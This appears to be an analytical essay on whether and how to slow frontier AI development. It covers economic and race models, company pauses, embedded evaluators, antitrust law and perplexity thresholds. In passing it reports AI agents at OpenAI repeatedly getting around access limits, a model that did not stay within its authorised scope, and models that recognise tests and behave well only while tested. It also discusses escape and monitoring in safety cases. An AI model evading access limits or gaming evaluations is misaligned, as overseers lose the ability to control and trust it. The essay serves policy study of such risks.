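Life-years leave out the wealth that AI might create. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares that wealth with the risk of extinction. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by g a year but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. It should continue as long as

g / δ > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

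In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is higher, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, so the first ratio rises until it also reaches 10 and society should stop.

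How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5 and society should not start at all, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

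His second model asks how large a single, one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking.

| γ | For 10% growth a year | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble, because the benefit people get from consumption has a ceiling. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because they directly offset the risk of death. Economists usually assume that γ is greater than 1, so medicine is a far stronger argument for speed than economic growth, at least for people who are already comfortable. Extra consumption is worth much more to people in the poorest countries.

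Neither model includes the option of waiting for AI to become safer, though Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, he reported that a pause was optimal in some cases.

### Learning before adoption becomes irreversible

Waiting can also help people find out how dangerous a technology is, even if it doesn't make the technology safer. This is the mechanism in Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each industry in their model can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster strikes, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ is the believed chance that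 the technology is disastrous and λ is how quickly a disaster would reveal itself, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In one illustration, the technology starts with a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Industries where the technology could do the least harm should adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If growth is 0.6 percentage points faster than before, full adoption should take about 40 years.

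With growth 1.8 points faster, it should take almost 60. This counterintuitive result arises because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total benefit. The result reverses if the damage from a disaster would be smaller than what the technology produces.

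Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries for a set time while letting companies in the safest ones decide for themselves.

The model's precise adoption times deserve little weight. It requires the technology to grow more slowly than people discount the future, which rules out the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AI. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour experiments in a few industries. That seems closer to the truth for AI, since running OpenAI's swarm showed researchers how it would behave. Slower adoption by customers also would not protect against a system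 that escapes from its developer.

### Whether time would reduce the risk

Acemoglu and Lensman set their starting chance of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of about 10% for existential risk in a survey of AI researchers. In the simplest case, if the risk is 10%, a year's delay must remove about 7% of that risk to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of work would remove, so we can only look at how people would use the time.

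A delay could benefit alignment research most. Researchers can now find a model that cheats, change how they train it, and check whether the next model still cheats. A training run takes months, so an extra year might allow a few more attempts before models become dangerous. Amodei gives no figure for how much a year or two would reduce the risk. Mowshowitz doubts that moderate caution and very competent operations would be enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that methods for weaker systems may not work on stronger ones, even a well-used year might reduce the danger very little.

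**Security work** is more predictable. Companies already know they need to protect model weights from theft and limit what agents can access during tests, and they could do a good deal of both in a year. This would reduce the chance of theft or escape, but it would not help much if a company deployed a misaligned model because it believed the model was safe.

**Public deliberation** would benefit from a delay only if legislators used the time. *Radical Optionality* notes that rules made too early may be badly designed, while rules made too late may have no effect. It recommends building the capacity now to govern AI, whatever one expects from the technology. In a year, a government could hire technical staff and require companies to report on their most capable models.

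A delay could also achieve almost nothing. Companies could continue capabilities research throughout, and an overhang could make the next jump larger. Regulation could keep safety staff busy with paperwork unrelated to the real dangers. Bostrom adds that a pause may come too early, before researchers have the systems they most need to study. If nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help more.

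For these reasons he prefers a decision rule to a fixed delay. In his model of safety testing, developers launch sooner if a system keeps passing its tests and continue working on it if it keeps failing. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

### A temporary halt may become permanent

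People might never lift a halt they meant to be brief. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who puts off getting into cold water, then finds the same reason to wait at each new time they set. Whenever the decision comes up, the people who control it might also be fairly young and healthy, and so have a personal interest in waiting longer.

In Bostrom's terms, a permanent halt is nearly as bad as a catastrophe for people now alive, because they would live 40 more years instead of 1,400. If the starting risk is 10%, a one-year halt with a 2% chance of becoming permanent would have to reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, up from about 0.7 without that chance. A long-lasting ban would therefore need much stronger evidence than a short postponement by one company.

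The danger of a permanent halt is smaller for those who care most about future generations. A halt is permanent for someone alive today if it outlasts them, but it would have to last millions of years to harm future generations more than a one-percentage-point risk of extinction would. If people gave up advanced AI forever, though, that might count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

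The risk that a pause lasts too long also depends on how it begins and ends. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses up its lead by pausing, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a popular movement against AI than if it comes from technical officials. An enforced global ban carries the greatest risk, because nobody could continue elsewhere. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most other cases.

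Supporters of a halt can reduce the risk that it lasts too long by setting an expiry date, so that extending it requires a new decision. The halt might then end before the danger has fallen. An exit condition, such as agreed evidence of safety, avoids this, but if nobody can ever meet the condition, the halt becomes a ban. A halt could just as easily be too short, because companies and investors would have strong reasons to push for an early end.

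### A less careful developer may take the lead

A delay by careful developers can increase the danger if someone else builds the dangerous system first. Imagine that a careful company would launch with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a year's delay would lower this to 8%. A rival would launch with a 20% risk. If s is the chance that the rival gets there first because of the delay, the average risk is

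8% + s × (20% − 8%)

The delay must bring the average risk down to about 9.3% to save more existing people than die because of it, so it is worthwhile only if s is below about 11%. If the rival's risk were 12%, s could be as high as 33%.

The strength of this objection therefore depends on how much safer the leader is and how large its lead is. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's precautions "woefully inadequate", and by his reckoning, losing the lead to another American company would do less harm. He also points out that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead encourage its rivals to go faster. He thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei implies.

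A company that delays risks being overtaken by its competitors. It can limit this risk by delaying only while it is ahead. An agreement that binds every serious competitor would remove the risk if nobody cheated, but if some did, development would continue in secret among the people least willing to keep their promises.

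## Why it is hard to slow down alone, and what companies have done

A company may want the whole industry to slow down and still race, because it can't make its rivals slow down too. If it would slow down once it knew the others were doing so, reliable information about its rivals may be enough. If it would race ahead anyway, it needs a penalty or some other reason not to.

### Two versions of the race

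Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. The payoff for racing alone matters most.

| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 in one game, 2 in the other | 1 |

In a simple model, two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, though they would each get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow down don't solve it because each company gains by breaking them. A fine of more than 1 for racing would solve it because each company would then do better by slowing down.

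If racing alone is worth only 2, each company prefers to slow as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let q be the chance that the other company slows. Slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so slowing is better if q is above one half. A company that trusts the other this much would slow without the threat of a fine.

The payoff for racing alone depends largely on how dangerous a company thinks racing is. A company might put the payoff at 4 if it expects the winner to take most of the market and thinks the danger is small, but at 2 if it thinks its own rushed AI could ruin the company. New evidence of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even if the law doesn't change.

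Companies' statements are weak evidence of which game they are in. In both games, a company that intends to race does better if it can persuade the other to slow. The July 2026 letter from AI company staff, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", but that pressure also exists in both games. Even a request for binding rules doesn't show which game the companies are in, because companies in either game prefer 3 each to 1 each.

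Companies' behaviour would be better evidence of whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. If one company slowed and could prove it, a rival in an assurance game would slow too, while a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on. Companies in an assurance game should also be willing to pay for proof of what the others are doing, even if nobody punishes cheats.

There is a little evidence of this kind. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, which is what a company in an assurance game would worry about. It also published its models' perplexity over time, even though those figures are commercially sensitive. But perplexity measures how capable a system is, not whether its developer has slowed down, and a well-known model of AI races suggests that this difference matters.

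### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Chance sets each team's skill level, c, and the team chooses its safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

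A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The leader therefore stays ahead only if

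(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it could be completely safe. The leader can therefore be more cautious when its lead is larger or the teams are less hostile to each other.

Extra teams make things worse because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

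More surprisingly, so does knowledge of one another's skill. Teams that know they are level will keep undercutting each other's precautions. A team that doesn't know even its own skill has to choose one safety level for every situation, and the best choice is 1/(ne) for n teams, or 1 if that is lower. The model's equations then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everyone's skill |
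|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The directions of these effects are more useful than their sizes, which are not estimates of real risk. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, that there is one race with one winner, and that teams can't make agreements or respond to one another's precautions.

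The result about information suggests that publishing capability scores could be risky, since companies that discover they are evenly matched may cut corners. It doesn't apply to information about precautions, because in an assurance game, proof that a rival has delayed a training run lets a company delay its own.

### How long the leads are

American companies probably lead Chinese ones by several months. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

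The leads between American companies are shorter and change hands often. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. By 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines benchmark results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 58 later that month. Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the strongest Chinese open-weight model on the index, had scored 46.

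Index points don't convert neatly into months of lead, and these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A company with a much stronger model in-house would have a longer lead than its rivals could see.

A lead of L months lasts L / (1 − v) months if the leader continues at a fraction v of its normal speed and the follower doesn't slow at all. A seven-month lead would last seven months if American companies stopped, and 14 if they went at half speed. If they only froze the size of their training runs, which would keep progress at about 41% of its normal speed, the lead would last roughly a year. Followers that learn from the leaders' released models would probably slow somewhat too, which would make the lead last longer.

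A company with a one-month lead over its nearest American rival could go at half speed for only two months before the rival caught up. American companies can therefore use most of their lead over China only if they slow down together.

### What companies promised, and what they stopped

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, this was a promise of low enmity towards careful rivals.

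So far OpenAI has not stopped any work because of the promise. It has not announced that any rival qualifies, and it has competed with Anthropic ever since former OpenAI staff founded that company. Some forecasters would say the timing condition is nearly met, since Lifland's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects are careful enough and how close they are to human-level AI, so outsiders can't easily show that it has broken the promise.

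Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No project stopped. The company said it would publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The new policy is what the race model predicts, because a developer without a lead can't be very cautious. But Anthropic began holding Mythos back the same month. In June, according to Tech Trenches, it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The offer makes sense in an assurance game, but the blog called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would refuse.

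In summer and autumn 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly got around limits on their access. In August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Holland & Knight adds that OpenAI slowed its wider development work and paused work on Astra. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days after the large run restarted.

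A broader pause followed in late September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

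But one of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. Anthropic had found problems with its own models by then, so it may not have been responding to OpenAI's restraint.

**Anthropic's delayed training run.** Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. It will postpone the run again if it isn't satisfied with its security by then, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work before it began a larger transfer of more than 100. It now trains its most sensitive models on computer clusters that few people can access. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also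 fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

OpenAI responded within hours with a statement that proposed common standards but included no matching delay or equivalent of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. One partial check is the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

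The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The company had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford a delay more easily than a start-up running short of money.

### Which game fits the record

Companies have slowed down while their rivals continued, which neither game predicts. In both, a company that expects its rival to race gets 0 for slowing and 1 for racing. For pauses this short, the payoff for slowing alone must be higher than in the games.

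A company may pause alone because doing so can prevent another embarrassing incident, a lawsuit or the theft of a model, and may also attract staff. Amodei calls this kind of competition a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would increase the benefit of caution even if no other company were cautious. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

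These benefits probably come early in a pause, while the commercial cost keeps growing. A company can gain from two weeks of extra security work and still lose from stopping for a year, so brief pauses are little reason to expect long ones. No company in this record stopped all its research into more capable AI, and the longest delay, Anthropic's four months with Mythos, applied to a model that already existed.

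The record doesn't show which game applies to longer pauses either. To find out, a company would have to slow down substantially, prove that it had, and wait to see what its rivals did, but so far companies have had no good way to prove a slowdown.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators, independent assessors whom companies let inside, might supply that proof. They would also see dangers that outside testing misses. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate: a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Apollo, a safety research organisation, wants to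 do this work itself, but July's attack on Hugging Face supports its first reason, because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

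The details support him. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement over time. For now, "employee-like" is a poor description, because an employee with those restrictions would struggle to do most jobs.

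**Resources.** Anthropic gave METR broader access, but only to a small team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. METR's staff still produced the November report that led several forecasters to change their dates, so even a small team can find something important, but it can't show that nothing else is wrong.

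**Independence.** Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide also differs from The American Conservative on the billion dollars, reporting that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least that much in AI safety over five years, so it isn't simply a fee for evaluation.

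Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites sources who say that both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

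The companies have secrets to protect, and an evaluator could carry a valuable method to a competitor. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies, and a company deciding whether to slow down most needs to know how its precautions compare with its rivals'.

Evaluators could check some facts about the pace of development, such as when a large training run began or how many chips it used, without revealing how a model works. At present, nobody has to give them those records, and no company has to wait for their approval.

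### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The Accord's main value is that it includes companies that never joined the call for a slowdown. If Meta appoints an auditor with real access, outsiders will learn things they could not have learned from any promise by Anthropic. But none of the Accord's commitments limits how fast a company develops AI, so it gives a company little assurance that its rivals will slow down if it does.

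A weak shared standard can also lead a company to drop a stronger promise of its own. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may do so, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning that promise.

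### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The obvious solution to an assurance game is for the companies to agree to slow down together. In the United States, that might break the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Courts treat some such agreements, including price fixing and agreements simply to restrict output, as illegal "per se", meaning they won't consider the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A promise by rivals to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like a restriction on output. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would take a very different view of companies that invested jointly in safety research but each kept its own timetable.

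Safety is not an automatic defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected a defence that rested on competition itself being harmful.

Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that antitrust law doesn't let rival companies decide for themselves when competing has become too risky, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

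The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present all this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

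The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether there was any agreement to slow down. Endorsing an essay that names no rate is very different from accepting a limit, and Anthropic released a new flagship model four days after the plaintiffs filed their suit. But the case could still discourage useful announcements, such as a company's public offer to slow down if others do. Such an offer could solve an assurance game, but a lawyer would now advise the company to be careful about making it.

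AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), but antitrust officials have little sympathy for the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet with any frontier company that has a specific concern.

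Antitrust law probably allows most joint safety work. Companies can share details of attacks, test one another's models and compare methods of containing agents. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more freedom than the argument about an antitrust waiver suggests. Agreements on speed are more difficult. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that each company may slow its own models, but that a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns.

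Governments have several ways to help, which differ in how much protection they give.

| What a government could do | What it would allow | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Issue guidance, as US agencies did for cybersecurity in 2014 | Sharing technical information about threats | Agreements on speed; private lawsuits |
| Review a specific plan in advance | A narrow agreement that officials have examined | Private lawsuits; officials may change their minds |
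| Use existing law on joint research | Joint safety research, with a lower risk of large damages | Agreements to restrict output |
| Pass an exemption | Whatever agreements Congress specifies | Whether companies use it against smaller rivals |
| Set the limit by law | A common limit without any private agreement | Whether the law sets the right limit |

In guidance and advance reviews, officials tell companies how they intend to use their own powers. Courts may find such statements persuasive, but customers and rivals can still sue. Both options are therefore a poor basis for an agreement that might cost each company billions of dollars. Only Congress can create a new exemption.

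A narrow exemption could let companies agree on a checkpoint or a delay but forbid them to discuss prices or customers. It could also expire after a year or two and require officials to attend the meetings. These conditions would partly answer Ferguson's objection, though companies could still choose checkpoints that are easy for them and hard for newcomers.

An antitrust exemption allows companies to slow down together but doesn't require them to. In an assurance game, that would be enough if they could also check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by cheating, so they would need a law that bound all of them and penalised violators. Such a law would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement with its competitors. American companies are generally free to lobby for such a law together,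 whatever the courts decide about their private agreements.

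## Limits tied to what a model can do

A capability threshold lets lawmakers be strict with dangerous models and leave harmless ones alone, provided someone measures the dangerous ability in time.

### From a test result to a decision

Most proposals follow the same four steps:

1. Evaluators measure an ability, such as how often a model can break into a well-defended network without help.
2. They compare the result with a threshold that somebody chose in advance.
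3. If the model has reached the threshold, its developer must show that its safeguards are good enough for a model that capable.
4. Somebody decides whether the next step can go ahead. This could be a public release, use inside the company or a larger training run.

The choice of "next step" matters. A rule that blocked only releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the model involved.

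The threshold also has to be below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. By METR's measure, the length of task that the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. With a test every three months, a model just under the threshold at one test could handle tasks 1.8 times as long by the next (2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8). If models became dangerous once they could finish 100-hour tasks, the threshold would need to be about 56 hours, and lower still if safeguards took time to build. Tests can also miss abilities that evaluators fail to draw out.

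The evidence in step 3 usually takes the form of a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must make the argument and the regulator checks it for flaws, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead.

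Suppose an AI company wants to let a new model do research on its internal network. It could argue that the model can't escape, that monitoring would catch an attempt, or that the model wouldn't try. The first claim is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once the model is good enough at hacking. The company then has to rely on monitoring, which requires people to understand what the model is doing, or on the model's alignment. Alignment is the hardest to show, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

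### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company policy built this way, and other developers later adopted their own. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, called such policies "if-then commitments" and compared them to an early version of a software product. He accepted that they were often vague and thinly justified. But he thought rigorous risk management for AI could easily take decades to develop, so companies should try something, notice the problems and revise it.

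However, a company can revise its policy to remove the part that is about to constrain it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it trained a model that needed the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build bioweapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic had by then replaced the promise. It had broad capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had originally committed to. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its website included a marked-up copy of the changes.

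Some revisions are improvements, as Karnofsky expected, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. They noted that models were already approaching the companies' own thresholds. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its "early warning" level for cyberattacks.

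### The perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a threshold that all frontier developers could share. He would base it on log-perplexity, L, the logarithm of perplexity, which is the model's average "surprise" per token:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | preceding text)

perplexity = e^L

Developers divide text into pieces called tokens. OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

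| Model | Log-perplexity, L | Perplexity, e^L | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities that OpenAI connects with this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

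OpenAI published only the figures for L. It doesn't state the base of the logarithm, so the next two columns assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for cross-entropy loss. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* uses "cross-entropy loss" as another name for L. If OpenAI used base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69, though the order of the models wouldn't change. A treaty or law would need to specify the base. People also often shorten "log-perplexity of 0.7" to "perplexity of 0.7", which is impossible because the lowest possible perplexity, that of a perfect predictor, is 1.

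Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when models reach 0.68–0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, which would make today's methods of checking alignment less reliable. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have people attack the safety cases, before anyone uses the models.

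He also wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. But he didn't propose a number for the first limit or a date for agreeing on it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that nobody has specified how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

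Pachocki's urgency comes from mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model at 0.76, solutions suddenly began to arrive one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring research would speed up enough to match it. OpenAI's scores already improved much faster in 2026 than before, though he attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

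### Would perplexity make a good limit?

A large advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that better methods don't weaken the limit. A model that scores 0.70 reaches it however little compute its training used. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes this point in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also track the score while a model trains, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

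**Different companies' scores aren't comparable.** Developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's system splits a file into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.76 per token, for a total "surprise" of 760. A second company's system splits the same file into 900 tokens, and its model predicts the whole file equally well. Its score is 760/900, or 0.84. That difference comes entirely from how the file was split, yet it is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed how it divides text after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company's own chart may not correct for this.

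Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but it would not help with the choice of data. A company that left most code out of pretraining and taught it to the model later could score badly on code and still end up with a model that is excellent at programming.

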